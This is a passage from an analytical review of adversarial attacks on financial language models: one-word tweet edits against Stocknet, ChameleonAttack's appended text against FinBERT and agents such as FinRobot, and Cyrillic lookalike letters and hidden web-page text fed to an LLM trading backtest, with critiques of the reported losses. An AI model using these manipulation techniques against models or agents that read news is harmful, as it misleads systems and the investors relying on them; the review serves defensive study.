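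The 31% for 25 candidates is close to the review's 30% for FinBERT on the same collection, although the two experiments chose and checked their paraphrases differently. Both figures depend on how long the search continues. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that a sentence is vulnerable when they find a paraphrase that changes its label, but if they find none, a longer search might still succeed.

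### One changed word in an added tweet

Social media users usually can't edit other people's posts, but they can add new ones. The attack in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore works by adding posts. The attacker picks a genuine tweet about a company, changes one word and posts the result as a quote tweet, which repeats an earlier tweet. A program that collects tweets about the company then receives both versions.

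The researchers attacked three models that use recent tweets and prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. Stocknet already existed, and the researchers built the other two, FinGRU and FinLSTM, around neural networks for sequences. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. It contained 10,824 instances, 1,408 of them for testing, and each instance was one stock on one day.

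The attack has to choose a tweet, a word in it and a synonym. Two budgets limit the choice:

number of altered tweets ≤ tweet budget

number of altered words in each tweet ≤ word budget

Suppose there are 20 tweets of 15 words each, and each word has 10 possible replacements. With a budget of one tweet and one word per tweet, the attacker has 20 × 15 × 10 = 3,000 options. If the tweet budget rises to two, there are about 4.3 million ways to change one word in each of two tweets.

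To avoid trying every combination, the researchers temporarily replace each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1. A word can then be "70% selected", and the model's gradients show which numbers to raise or lower to worsen the prediction. At the end, the program selects the options with the highest numbers. One version, joint optimisation, adjusts the choices of tweet, word and synonym together. The other, alternating greedy optimisation, switches between trying out tweets and words to find those that most increase the model's error and using gradients to choose the synonym.

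The table gives the attack success rate with both budgets at one. The researchers attacked only predictions that were correct beforehand.

| Model | Random change | Joint optimisation | Alternating optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

Against FinLSTM, the random change used for comparison was more than half as successful as the better search. It also adds a tweet, so part of its effect may come from the repetition rather than the altered word. Larger budgets raised the success rates only slightly. Deleting a word worked less well than replacing one, with a success rate of 12.1% against Stocknet under joint optimisation. Replacing the original tweet with the altered one worked much better than adding the altered one alongside it, presumably because the original no longer counteracted the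 change.

The synonyms came from a measure of how similarly people use words, which does not guarantee a natural sentence. In the paper's main example, a tweet about the mining company BHP says details are expected to be "filled in" on Tuesday. The attack replaces "filled" with "exercised". A reader would probably take the result for a mistake but would not think the news had changed.

Xie and colleagues then simulated trading with Stocknet. Each day, the simulation split its money equally among the shares that the model predicted would rise, then sold them a day later. After about two years, the portfolio was worth 75% of its starting value without the attack and 43% with it.

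The strategy lost a quarter of its money even without an attacker, so it is a poor stand-in for a system that a firm would keep running. A bigger problem is that the simulation targets only correct predictions, which an attacker could not pick out without knowing tomorrow's prices. Attacking every prediction would sometimes turn a wrong one into a right one and help the investor. The dataset also omits days when a share moved by roughly half a percent or less, and nobody can identify those days in advance. The attacker would also need the model's gradients and would have to keep posting for two years. The success rates are good evidence that one word can change a prediction, but the simulated loss is a weak guide to what an attacker could achieve.

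### Adding text to the end of a sentence

*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rates against FinBERT. Its method, ChameleonAttack, adds text after the original sentence without changing the sentence itself.

The first stage searches for tokens that push the model towards a wrong answer. As in the work of Xie and colleagues, the program starts with a mixture of options and uses gradients to adjust it. Here the mixture is a set of weights over the whole vocabulary for each added token. The program must eventually choose one real token for each position. If it simply picks the token with the highest weight, the attack may stop working, because the model's wrong answer depended on the mixture.

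The program therefore narrows the mixture gradually. The number of tokens that it allows in each position is

allowed tokens = e^(number of errors in producing the attacker's chosen output)

where e is about 2.72. With one error left, it allows an average of 2.72 tokens by choosing randomly between two and three. With no errors left, e⁰ = 1, so a single token remains. In a test on FinBERT, this method succeeded on 92.5% of sentences, compared with 72.8% for simply taking the highest weight.

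The tokens from the first stage usually make no sense to a reader. The second stage rewrites them as fluent prose using a version of T5, a Google model that converts one text into another. This raised naturalness from 1.3 to 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The success rate barely fell, from 93.1% to 92.5%, even though the rewriting replaces many of the tokens that the first stage had selected.

The attack succeeded against FinBERT on 91.3% to 93.4% of texts across three datasets of financial news and social media posts. The 93.4% figure, which the paper highlights, is for positive tweets in one of the datasets. The attack needs full access to the model, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge limits its use against closed systems.

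These figures need caution for two reasons. First, added text can add information. If someone appends a sentence about falling orders to a report of rising profits, a model that changes its label from positive to neutral may be right. The attacked sentences scored 0.85 out of 1 for similarity to the originals, but that measure covers general content and could stay high when the tone changes. The high success rate therefore does not show that FinBERT fails on a headline whose meaning is intact. Second, the paper concludes that human evaluators cannot perceive the changes, but it describes no test with people. A language model rated the naturalness, and the main text includes no attacked sentence for readers to judge.

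The other reason is the comparison with TextFooler, a 2020 attack that ranks words by removing them and replaces the influential ones with synonyms. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler succeeded on only 6.1% to 8.7% of texts for FinBERT and 9.1% to 12.3% for BERT. Yet TextFooler's creators had significantly reduced BERT's accuracy in text classification, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues' summary. Financial sentences may be harder to attack, or Liu and colleagues may have allowed fewer changes. It is difficult to tell because the main text of their paper gives no settings for TextFooler.

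TextFooler's 9% success rate looks oddly low beside another result. When Liu and colleagues replaced their gradient search with a random one, the added text still succeeded against FinBERT on 12.3% of sentences, so random additions did better than a targeted search for synonyms. Either FinBERT is unusually resistant to synonyms, which fits poorly with the paraphrase results, or something in the test limited TextFooler. ChameleonAttack may still be much stronger than replacing words, but the gap between 93% and 9% probably exaggerates the difference.

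The researchers also attacked AI agents that use larger models to analyse financial news. For these agents, "attack success rate" instead means the drop in accuracy. FinRobot's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%, which the paper reports as a success rate of 53 percentage points.

The attack success rates in the table are not comparable. Xie and colleagues count only predictions that were correct before the attack, while Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari count sentences for which at least one of many paraphrases worked. The targets, texts and permitted changes also differ.

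| Attack | Access needed | What a reader sees | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 rewrites, Leippold | The word lists | A fluent rewrite | Keyword dictionaries | Close to 99% of negative sentences |
| GPT-4o paraphrases, Leippold and Turetken | The model's sentence vectors and its output | A fluent paraphrase | FinBERT | 30% to 54% of predictions changed, according to the review |
| Paraphrase search, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari | The model's output for the search, its internals for the vulnerability measure | A paraphrase | FinBERT | Up to 39% of sentences |
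| One word in an added tweet, Xie and colleagues | The model's gradients | A near-copy of a tweet with one odd word | Stocknet | 16.8% of correct predictions |
| ChameleonAttack, Liu and colleagues | The model's gradients | Extra text after the original | FinBERT | 91.3% to 93.4% of texts |

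## What happened when altered headlines reached a simulated trading system?

A changed label costs a trader money only if it changes an order, and the cost depends on how the share price then moves. Rizvani and colleagues therefore ran backtests with and without altered headlines and compared the portfolio's final value. They had searched 25,207 papers from security, machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found none that measured such an attack on a complete trading system built around a language model. The earlier experiment with altered tweets did simulate trading losses, but its attacker knew the models' internals and kept posting for two years, whereas Rizvani and colleagues tested an outsider who acts on a single day.

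### The portfolio without an attack

In *The Ephemeral Threat*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025) had already built and released the code for a system that trades on price forecasts alone. For the new study, they added company matching and sentiment scoring and ran the strategy in Backtrader, a backtesting program.

The system trades shares in ten large US companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla, Eli Lilly, JPMorgan Chase and ExxonMobil. The researchers chose them because their shares are easy to buy and sell, they represent several sectors, and the press writes about them often. Prices came from Yahoo Finance and headlines from Refinitiv. The researchers are not allowed to publish the headlines, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment exactly has to buy them.

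The LSTM that forecasts prices reads 50 days of data one day at a time and carries a memory, a list of numbers, from each day to the next. At each step, small trained units called gates set how much of the memory to keep, how much of the new day's data to add and how much of the result to pass on. An event from several weeks ago can therefore still influence the forecast. Training adjusts the gates to bring forecasts for past days closer to the actual prices. The researchers kept the LSTM from their earlier system, although they cite a comparison in which a newer type of model, the Transformer, forecast more accurately on eight of ten financial datasets. An attack on headlines does not change the price data, so it does not change the LSTM's forecasts.

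The researchers trained the price models on data from January 2013 to December 2023 and ran the backtest from February 2024 to April 2025. The simulated portfolio started with $1 million and paid half a cent per share in transaction costs, plus slippage, which is the gap between the expected price and the price at which an order executes. The paper gives slippage as 0.02 without a unit, which most likely means two cents a share. The system invested a fixed fraction of its capital for each signal strong enough to act on.

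Without an attack, the system with FinBERT had a cumulative return of 19.22%, a gain of $192,200. The version that traded on price forecasts alone gained 7.9%, so reading the news added about 11.3 percentage points in this simulation. The researchers ran this comparison to check their design, because a firm would not use a news reader that made its system less profitable, and an attack on such a system would mean little.

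### One stock on one day

The attacker, who might be a competitor or a vandal, wants the system to earn less. The study does not model any profit for the attacker. In the backtest, the attacker knows only one of the system's ten stocks, perhaps from earlier trades, and changes only the headlines about that stock, not the text of the articles. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed practitioners and examined news-collecting software to see whether altered text could reach a real system, but in the backtest they assumed that it did.

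The attack alters every headline that mentions the chosen stock on the day of the attack, although the paper sometimes describes it as a change to a single headline. On 1 August 2024, for example, nine headlines mentioned Nvidia.

For each stock and each day with at least one headline about it, the researchers did the following:

1. Run the backtest with unaltered headlines.
2. Alter that stock's headlines on that day only.
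3. Run the whole backtest again with the same prices, costs and trading rules.
4. Record what the language model got wrong, whether any order changed and how much the final return differed.

They put the number of combinations at

10 stocks × 420 days × 2 attacks = 8,400

This is an upper limit, because there is nothing to alter on days when a stock has no headlines. Each combination is a separate simulation with one attacked day, so an average loss of three percentage points is the average effect of one day's attack, not the accumulated effect of hundreds.

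One wrong order can still affect all the trades that follow. Suppose the system fails to buy Nvidia on Monday and spends the leftover cash on ExxonMobil on Tuesday. From then on, the attacked portfolio and the unaltered one hold different shares and have different amounts to invest. Rizvani and colleagues attribute the final losses to this kind of cascade.

The first of the two attacks replaces Latin letters in the company's name with Cyrillic lookalikes. It changes four of the eight letters in "Alphabet". In the paper's appendix, the altered form of Nvidia's name appears to differ from the original only in the last letter, so the attack probably changed just one letter of the name in the nine Nvidia headlines, although the general description of the method suggests changes throughout the name. The researchers did not test whether people notice the substitutes.

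### Words that a browser leaves out

The second attack adds words that a reader never sees. A web page's code contains both the text and markup, which controls how the browser displays the text. Markup can hide a passage by making the browser skip it, shrink its letters to nothing or print it in the colour of the background. Web designers also have legitimate reasons to make the browser skip text, such as keeping a menu closed until someone clicks on it.

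A program that collects news usually extracts the words from a page's code rather than displaying the page as a browser would. Unless it is designed to check the display instructions, it extracts hidden words too. The language model then receives a headline with an extra phrase that doesn't appear on the screen.

Rizvani and colleagues added the same short phrase about losses and job cuts to every headline. The phrase didn't have to sound natural, because it was hidden from human readers. Unlike Liu and colleagues, who also added text, they needed neither the model's gradients nor a second model to make the wording natural.

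FinBERT's negative score for such a headline is reasonable, because the text it receives does contain bad news. The fault lies in the earlier step that passed on words a reader of the page could not see. With homoglyphs and misleading paraphrases, the model instead incorrectly scores words that the reader also sees.

Hidden text can also contain instructions to the model, such as an order to ignore its task. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Rizvani and colleagues mention this attack but did not test it, and FinBERT could not follow an instruction.

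It is unclear whether the models received the HTML markup or only the words. The paper's illustration of the attack shows the headline and the hidden phrase as plain text. The researchers write that their prompts never mention HTML, yet the sentiment prompt in the appendix includes a warning that the text may contain it. This matters for large general-purpose models because they can interpret display instructions. Such a model could detect from the markup that a phrase was hidden and disregard it, but from plain text it could only detect that the phrase fits the headline badly.

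### The nine Nvidia headlines

The table gives FinBERT's sentiment scores for the nine headlines from 1 August 2024, to show how the two attacks affect one day's score. Rizvani and colleagues list the attacks separately and in a different order, so the last column is matched to the others by the unaltered scores.

| Headline | Unaltered | Lookalike letters in the name | Hidden bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
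| 1 | 0.713 | 0.787 | -0.936 |
| 2 | 0.854 | 0.851 | -0.883 |
| 3 | 0.908 | 0.908 | -0.558 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.029 | -0.945 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.808 | -0.939 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.808 | -0.939 |
| 7 | -0.290 | -0.210 | -0.961 |
| 8 | -0.290 | -0.068 | -0.961 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.918 | -0.916 |

Without an attack, the system failed to match only headline 3 to Nvidia. With lookalike letters, it matched none of the nine, so the scores in the third column never entered Nvidia's average. Hidden text reversed the seven positive scores and lowered the two negative ones further. Headline 4 was almost neutral before the attack and among the most negative after it, so the hidden phrase can dominate a headline that has no strong tone.

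Headlines 5 and 6 have identical scores in every column and are probably copies of one story. When a feed delivers a story twice, the story counts twice in the day's average, and so does the effect of any attack on it.

The scores also show how far each attack moved the average that the system trades on. The eight matched headlines have a mean of 0.448. With lookalike letters, Nvidia has no headlines left. If the system counts such a day as zero, the weekly average falls by

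0.448 ÷ 7 = 0.064

With hidden text, and assuming that the system still matches the same eight headlines, their mean becomes -0.935. The weekly average falls by

(0.448 + 0.935) ÷ 7 = 0.198

This is about three times as much. The backtest is consistent with the arithmetic, because on this day hidden text lowered the final return more than lookalike letters did. The paper shows this difference only in charts, without giving numbers. Both versions of the system still made a profit.

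Rizvani and colleagues write that the daily sentiment went from positive to strongly negative, although they use the symbol for the weekly average. The daily score certainly changed that much, but the weekly average would have turned negative only if the other six days averaged below about 0.16.

### FinBERT on every stock and day

Because a single date could be unusual, the researchers attacked Nvidia's headlines on each day in turn. Lookalike letters lowered the average final return from 19.22% to about 17.5%, a difference of $17,200 on the starting capital. Hidden text lowered it to about 16.0%, a difference of $32,200.

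Across all ten stocks, the system failed to match 5,957 of 6,012 headlines with lookalike letters (99.1%) to the right company. Roughly 600 of these would have failed even without the attack, because the system matched only 90.04% of the unaltered headlines.

The 6,012 headlines cover ten stocks over 420 days, an average of about 1.4 per stock per day. Nvidia's nine headlines on 1 August were well above that average. For a typical stock and day, an attacker would need to alter only one or two headlines to remove all the news.

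Hidden text reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines (the paper's introduction gives 67%). The other 34.4% may include headlines whose scores also fell, because a headline that was already negative does not count as a reversal, even if its score falls from -0.29 to -0.96. The mean score fell by 1.03, more than half the distance between the best and worst possible scores.

The table shows what these errors did to the portfolio's final return. All changes are in percentage points.

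| Result with FinBERT | Lookalike letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines affected | 99.1% not matched | 65.6% reversed |
| Mean change in cumulative return | -3.67 | -3.18 |
| Worst case | -17.7 | -17.7 |
| Best case for the investor | +4.58 | Not reported |

A change of -3.67 percentage points means that the portfolio gained about 15.6% instead of 19.22%, or $36,700 less profit on $1 million. The reduction is about a third of the 11.3 points that reading the news had added, which is a lot for one bad day in fourteen months. This worst-case figure covers the whole fourteen months, although the abstract describes it as a reduction in annual returns.

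In that worst case, the attack altered Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024. The portfolio still made money, but its gain shrank to about 1.5%. The price-only system had gained 7.9%, so the attacked investor would have done better without a news reader. Lookalike letters and hidden text caused the same reduction on the same date. The paper notes this coincidence but doesn't explain it; both attacks may have cancelled the same profitable purchase.

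An altered headline can also help the investor by preventing a bad trade. The best case came one day later, on 29 February, when lookalike letters in Nvidia's headlines raised the final return by 4.58 points. The paper doesn't report how often the lookalike attack helped, but two of its averages set a minimum. The mean change was -3.67, while the mean size of the change, which ignores whether it was a gain or a loss, was 4.46. If losses and gains are each averaged over all the trials, then

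losses = (4.46 + 3.67) ÷ 2 = 4.07

gains = (4.46 − 3.67) ÷ 2 = 0.40

No single gain was larger than 4.58 points, so at least about 9% of trials (0.40 ÷ 4.58) must have left the investor with more money. Hidden text lowered the return in 77.3% of trials and raised it or left it unchanged in the rest. In the trials where the return fell, it must therefore have fallen by an average of at least 4.1 points (3.18 ÷ 0.773).

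An attacker cannot tell in advance how much damage an attack on a given day will do. Finding the worst date took thousands of simulations using the system's own models and prices from the following months. The mean is therefore a better guide to what an outsider could expect than the worst-case figure of 17.7 points.

Two results are surprising. Lookalike letters changed at least one order in every trial, even though losing a headline moves the weekly average only a little and would often leave the signal on the same side of the threshold. Lookalike letters also did more damage on average than hidden text, even though hidden text can move a score about twice as far and did more damage in the Nvidia trials. The paper explains neither result, and both affect how much the losses can be trusted.

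### Ten models compared

Rizvani and colleagues then replaced FinBERT with nine other models. Two of them, FinGPT and FinLLaMA, specialise in finance. The other seven are general-purpose models. Gemini Pro 1.5 is from Google, and the other six are from OpenAI (GPT-5, O3, O3 Pro, 4o, 4o-mini and one listed in the paper as 4o-mini-high). The researchers tested GPT-5 in August 2025 and the other general-purpose models in July 2025. The finance models were fixed versions that anyone can download, and the FinBERT release dates from 2020. The results therefore don't cover models released after the summer of 2025.

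Every model received the same instructions, with settings that made its answers as repeatable as possible. The researchers did not retry prompts or take a vote among several answers. They report consistent results from repeating the main experiments with the tickers in a different order and with other answer formats.

Without an attack, the FinLLaMA version earned the most, 19.5%, followed by FinBERT with 19.2% and FinGPT with 17.0%. The general-purpose models earned between 15.2% (Gemini) and 16.8% (O3). Rizvani and colleagues conclude that models trained for finance earn more. But FinGPT earned only 0.2 percentage points more than O3, so the evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from FinLLaMA and FinBERT.

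Where the table shows two numbers, the first is for lookalike letters and the second is for hidden text. Changes in return are in percentage points.

| Model | Matching accuracy, before → after lookalike letters | Scores reversed by hidden text | Days affected | Mean size of change in return | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 96.7% → 88.4% | 40.0% | 8.3% / 9.1% | 0.5 / 0.7 | 2.0 / 2.4 |
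| GPT-5 | 94.5% → 50.0% | 43.0% | 44.5% / 46.8% | 2.0 / 2.1 | 7.0 / 7.6 |
| O3 Pro | 95.0% → 46.4% | 86.4% | 48.6% / 51.2% | 2.2 / 2.4 | 8.0 / 8.5 |
| 4o | 94.9% → 36.0% | 45.0% | 58.9% / 60.4% | 2.6 / 2.7 | 10.0 / 10.8 |
| 4o-mini-high | 94.4% → 35.7% | 80.7% | 58.7% / 61.0% | 2.6 / 2.8 | 10.0 / 11.2 |
| 4o-mini | 89.4% → 14.1% | 46.0% | 75.3% / 76.1% | 3.5 / 3.6 | 13.5 / 14.0 |
| FinGPT | 93.2% → 12.8% | 84.0% | 80.4% / 81.2% | 4.0 / 4.1 | 16.0 / 16.3 |
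| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% → 12.1% | 86.0% | 79.2% / 80.3% | 3.8 / 3.9 | 15.0 / 15.4 |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% → 11.2% | 85.0% | 79.7% / 80.6% | 3.9 / 4.0 | 16.0 / 16.1 |
| FinBERT | 90.0% → 0.9% | 65.6% | 100% / 77.3% | 4.5 / 3.2 | 17.7 / 17.7 |

The mean size of change counts gains and losses alike, so it is somewhat larger than the mean loss. FinBERT's 3.2 for hidden text is an exception because it matches the mean change of -3.18, in which gains offset losses. This figure therefore probably understates FinBERT's vulnerability compared with the other models.

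Of the ten models, only O3 still matched more than half of the headlines with lookalike letters, at 88.4%. Lookalike letters changed the outcome on about one day in twelve. Rizvani and colleagues report that O3, which reasons before it answers, recognised the Cyrillic letters and corrected them. Reasoning alone cannot explain this, because O3 Pro lost almost six times as many percentage points of accuracy as O3 did. Accuracy on ordinary news did not predict these differences. FinGPT was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 before the attack, but only about a quarter as accurate as GPT-5 after it.

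O3 stood out less against hidden text, which still reversed 40% of its scores. GPT-5, 4o and 4o-mini did only slightly worse. A model can therefore resist one attack but not the other. Lookalike letters caused 4o-mini to lose most of its matches, yet it had one of the lower reversal rates. O3 Pro was among the better models at matching but had the highest reversal rate.

The reversal rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's figures for the average change in sentiment. For the general-purpose models, a reversal from good news to bad lowers a score from +1 to -1. If 46% of 4o-mini's scores fell by 2 and the rest stayed the same, its average would fall by 0.92, but the paper reports a rise of 0.02. For 4o, it reports 45% reversals and a fall of only 0.04. Either hidden bad news turned almost as many scores from negative to positive as from positive to negative, which would be strange, or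 the two columns measure different things. The figures for O3 are consistent, since 40% reversals should lower the average by 0.80 and the reported fall is 0.90. However, the researchers describe 0.90 as the average for reversed headlines only, which would be too small, since a change from +1 to -1 is a fall of 2.

After the attack, O3's confidence rose by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 4o-mini-high's rose by an average of 0.45. FinBERT's did not change. An operator who set the system to ignore low-confidence scores would therefore have kept many of the wrong scores, and might have given them more weight than the correct ones they replaced.

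The portfolio results for hidden text also do not follow the reversal rates. Hidden text reversed a similar share of scores for O3 and 4o-mini, yet it affected 9.1% of days for O3 and 76.1% for 4o-mini. In every version except FinBERT's, hidden text affected about as many days as lookalike letters did, even where the model handled the two attacks very differently. The matching and reversal columns come directly from the models' answers and are easier to interpret than the columns about days and returns.

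If the returns are taken at face value, they put a price on robustness. O3 earned 2.4 points less than FinBERT on unaltered news. After one day of lookalike letters, the FinBERT version would average about 15.6% and the O3 version about 16.3%, so a single attacked day is enough to reverse their order. A firm that expects such a day with probability p would earn the same from both when

19.2 − 3.67p = 16.8 − 0.5p

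which gives a p of about 0.76. Below that probability, FinBERT still has the higher expected return. With hidden text, the two are almost level even if an attack is certain. This calculation treats O3's mean change of 0.5 as a pure loss and leaves out the cost of running the larger model. It also assumes that the firm does nothing to clean the text, although a simple filter that Rizvani and colleagues wrote undid all of their own letter substitutions.

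## How far can the reported losses be trusted?

Rizvani and colleagues present good evidence that language models misread altered headlines, but much weaker evidence for the size of the trading loss. They compared the models' answers before and after each change across thousands of headlines. Earlier studies by Boucher and colleagues and by Pajola and Conti found similar failures in other models. The loss estimate comes from one simulated system, ten stocks and a single stretch of market history, and some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. The calculations that follow are not from the study, but they use its figures unless marked as invented.

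### A loss much larger than the average gain

Without an attack, the system with FinBERT gained 19.22% of its starting capital, or 19.22 points. Fourteen months contain about 290 trading days, so ten stocks give about 2,900 stock-days (one stock on one day). The average gain per stock-day is

19.22 ÷ 2,900 = 0.0066 points

An altered headline affects the weekly average for seven days. If the system lost everything that it would have earned on that stock during those days, the average cost would be

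7 × 0.0066 = 0.05 points

The reported mean loss from lookalike letters is 3.67 points, about 80 times as much.

This comparison is rough, because a trading system may earn most of its money on a few days. Nvidia's shares rose 13% on one day of the backtest. If the system had a tenth of its capital in Nvidia (an invented figure, since the paper does not give the real one), it earned 1.3 points that day, about 200 times the average. Missing such a day would lower the return by far more than 0.05 points. The researchers also attacked only stock-days with headlines. News is more common around large price moves, so their trials probably included more of the profitable days than a random selection would.

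Even so, concentrated gains cannot explain the whole gap. Each stock-day falls within the affected week of at most seven attacks. If all the profit came from days that seven attacks affected, and the other days broke even, the total losses across all trials would be about 7 × 19.22 = 135 points. For the mean to reach 3.67, there could have been only 37 trials, with more than 160 headlines each. The total could be higher if large gains and losses cancelled out over the period, but with 1,000 trials, the gains on profitable days would still need to add up to more than 500 points. Most of the reported loss must therefore come from trades made after the affected week.

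### How one changed order affects later trades

After seven days, the altered headline drops out of the weekly average. The system's signals then match those in the run without an attack, and only its cash and holdings can still differ.

A difference in portfolio size alone has little effect on the final result. If the attacked portfolio is 1% smaller after that week and the system then makes the same trades in the same proportions, the portfolio ends 1% smaller, about 1.2 points below the original result. For the gap to be larger, the later trades must differ, for instance because the attack left the system without cash to buy a share that then rises. The paper mentions limits on capital but does not explain how the system chooses between competing orders.

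*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, recommends rerunning the whole strategy when a change can affect later trades. Rizvani and colleagues did this, and a calculation limited to the attacked order would have missed the later effects. However, the result of a full rerun also depends on luck in the later trades.

In the study, the changes to later trades mostly hurt the investor, with losses averaged over all trials about ten times the gains. If the trades had merely become different, they should have helped about as often as they hurt. One possible reason for the imbalance is that most of the ten shares rose, so holding fewer of them usually cost money. Another is that the original run was lucky, which could happen without anyone choosing a favourable run. If the 19.22% came from an unusually fortunate sequence of trades, almost any disturbance,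 even one unrelated to misleading news, would tend to produce a more ordinary result.

### The missing control

A control experiment could separate the effect of the attack from luck. For each stock on each day, the researchers could add a small random number to the weekly sentiment average, as often positive as negative and about as large as the shift the attack caused. They would then rerun the backtest many times with new random numbers. If the random changes had an average effect near zero, the attack would be the likely cause of the 3.67-point loss. If they also lowered the return by 3 points on average, most of the loss could be explained by any disturbance of this size.

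Rizvani and colleagues do not report comparing their attack with random changes. Xie and colleagues made this comparison for their attack on tweets, but only for the effect on predictions. Xu and colleagues recommend a related check called a synthetic-null test, which runs the complete trading process on artificial data that contain no real pattern. A profit on such data can indicate a flaw in the process, but it can also be a false alarm.

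The large number of trials does not replace a control. All the trials for a given model use the same prices and are compared with the same original run, so a lucky original run would bias them all in the same direction. As Xu and colleagues point out, rerunning a strategy does not create new market histories. This dependence between trials also weakens the statistical test Rizvani and colleagues used to confirm that O3 was more robust than the other models. A standard t-test assumes independent trials, but attacks on the same stock on two consecutive days share six of their seven affected days.

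### Why did the weaker change cost more?

On the Nvidia day, hidden text lowered the weekly average about three times as much as lookalike letters did, if a missing day counts as zero. Across all ten stocks, however, lookalike letters caused a larger mean loss, 3.67 points compared with 3.18 for hidden text.

The Nvidia trials did not cause this reversal, because hidden text was also more damaging than lookalike letters in those trials (3.2 points against 1.7). If each stock had roughly the same number of trials, the other nine stocks must have lost an average of about 3.9 points to lookalike letters and 3.2 to hidden text.

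Bad news may explain part of the difference. If lookalike letters cause the system to lose a negative headline, it can buy the stock, whereas hidden bad news only makes that headline more negative, which often doesn't change the trade. Lookalike letters can therefore cause errors on days when hidden text does not. Separate results for good and bad news would test this explanation, but the paper does not report them. Without them, ranking the two attacks by lost profit does not show which one misleads the system more.

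### Figures that agree too closely

The table compares the fall in matching accuracy with the share of days on which lookalike letters affected the system. The fourth column divides the mean size of the change in return by the share of affected days, which gives the average size of the change on an affected day if returns on the other days did not change.

| Model | Fall in matching accuracy (points) | Days affected | Implied change per affected day (points) | Worst loss (points) |
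|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 8.32 | 8.3% | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 44.50 | 44.5% | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| O3 Pro | 48.59 | 48.6% | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 4o | 58.93 | 58.9% | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| 4o-mini-high | 58.73 | 58.7% | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| 4o-mini | 75.28 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 79.22 | 79.2% | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| FinGPT | 80.41 | 80.4% | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| FinLLaMA | 79.70 | 79.7% | 4.9 | 16.0 |
| FinBERT | 89.14 | 100.0% | 4.5 | 17.7 |

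For nine of the ten models, the second and third columns agree to one decimal place, although they should measure different things. Matching accuracy counts headlines, while the days column should count simulations in which the attack changed the trading. Some days have one headline and others have nine, and losing a headline does not always move the signal across the threshold. Nine agreements are therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers probably calculated the days column from the matching results rather than from the trades.

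The O3 row has another problem. If the attack had any effect on only 8.3% of days, the average change on those days must have been about 6 points to produce the overall average of 0.5, yet the worst loss was 2 points. Large gains could produce a 6-point average change, but the paper describes the change as a drop. If the 0.5-point average instead covers only the affected days, the average over all O3 trials would be about 0.04 points.

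FinBERT's figure of 100% is also hard to explain, because the system had failed to match about 600 headlines even before the attack. If one of these was the only headline for a stock that day, lookalike letters had no matched news to remove and should not have changed any order. Every attack could have changed an order only if almost all of those 600 headlines appeared on the same day as one that the system did match. For hidden text, FinBERT's days figure is 77.3%, the same as the share of trials in which the return fell. The column may therefore count changed orders for one attack and reduced returns for the other.

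A smaller concern is that the researchers' manual checks found no errors in company matching or in the sentiment scores of 7,000 headlines. The matching result is compatible with FinBERT's 90% accuracy if they checked only headlines that had received a ticker. The nine Nvidia headlines fit this explanation, since eight were matched correctly and one was not recognized. The sentiment result is less plausible, because even at the 97.2% accuracy FinBERT reached on sentences from its own training, it would have made about 200 errors.

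An unclear column definition or a mistake in preparing a table could account for most of these inconsistencies, so they do not show that the simulated returns are wrong. But the share of affected days cannot be used as separate evidence that the attacks changed trades, and the comparison between models is less reliable than the reported decimal places imply.

### Had the models already seen the test period?

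Look-ahead bias occurs when a backtest uses information that was not yet available on the simulated date. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Trading* that it makes a strategy look better than it will be in real trading. Rizvani and colleagues guarded against the usual form by training the price models on earlier data and using next-day orders.

Future information can also enter through the language model, because its training text may describe the test period. If the model has memorised that a share rose, it may score the headlines from before the rise more favourably. That would raise the simulated profit and so the amount an attack could remove. Benhenda (2026) writes in *Look-Ahead-Bench* that simulated returns often collapse after the period covered by a model's training text.

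This cannot explain the main result, because the FinBERT release dates from 2020 and the backtest began in 2024. The risk differs among the other models. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on dated facts about US share prices, interest rates and the economy. It found that GPT-5's knowledge extended into the third quarter of 2024, which covers roughly the first eight months of the backtest. GPT-4o's stated training cutoff is October 2023, before the backtest began.

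GPT-5 correctly answered 76% of the questions counted in its knowledge score, compared with about 27% expected from guessing, but it reported prior knowledge of only 38% of the answers. When the researchers told it to answer as if on an earlier date, it almost stopped reporting prior knowledge, but its accuracy fell by only one point. Adding such an instruction to the prompts of Rizvani and colleagues would therefore not have removed the risk of prior knowledge.

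The results show no obvious benefit from the models' memory of past prices. The GPT-5 version gained 15.8%, slightly less than the 4o version's 16.3%. The models were also asked to judge tone, which gives remembered prices less scope to influence the answer than predicting returns would. Neither point rules out an effect, because the models differ in many other ways. Memory could also reduce the measured damage if a model recognised a headline despite the altered letters.

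One remedy is to test only the period after a model's knowledge cutoff, but for GPT-5 that leaves about seven months. Li, Wang and Ma (2026) write in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* that long backtests can mislead, while the periods after the cutoff are too short for reliable conclusions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) offer a statistical test in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They ask the model whether it recalls the direction of a past price move, then check whether its forecasts are more accurate where its recall is stronger. If so, memory probably contributes to the apparent skill.

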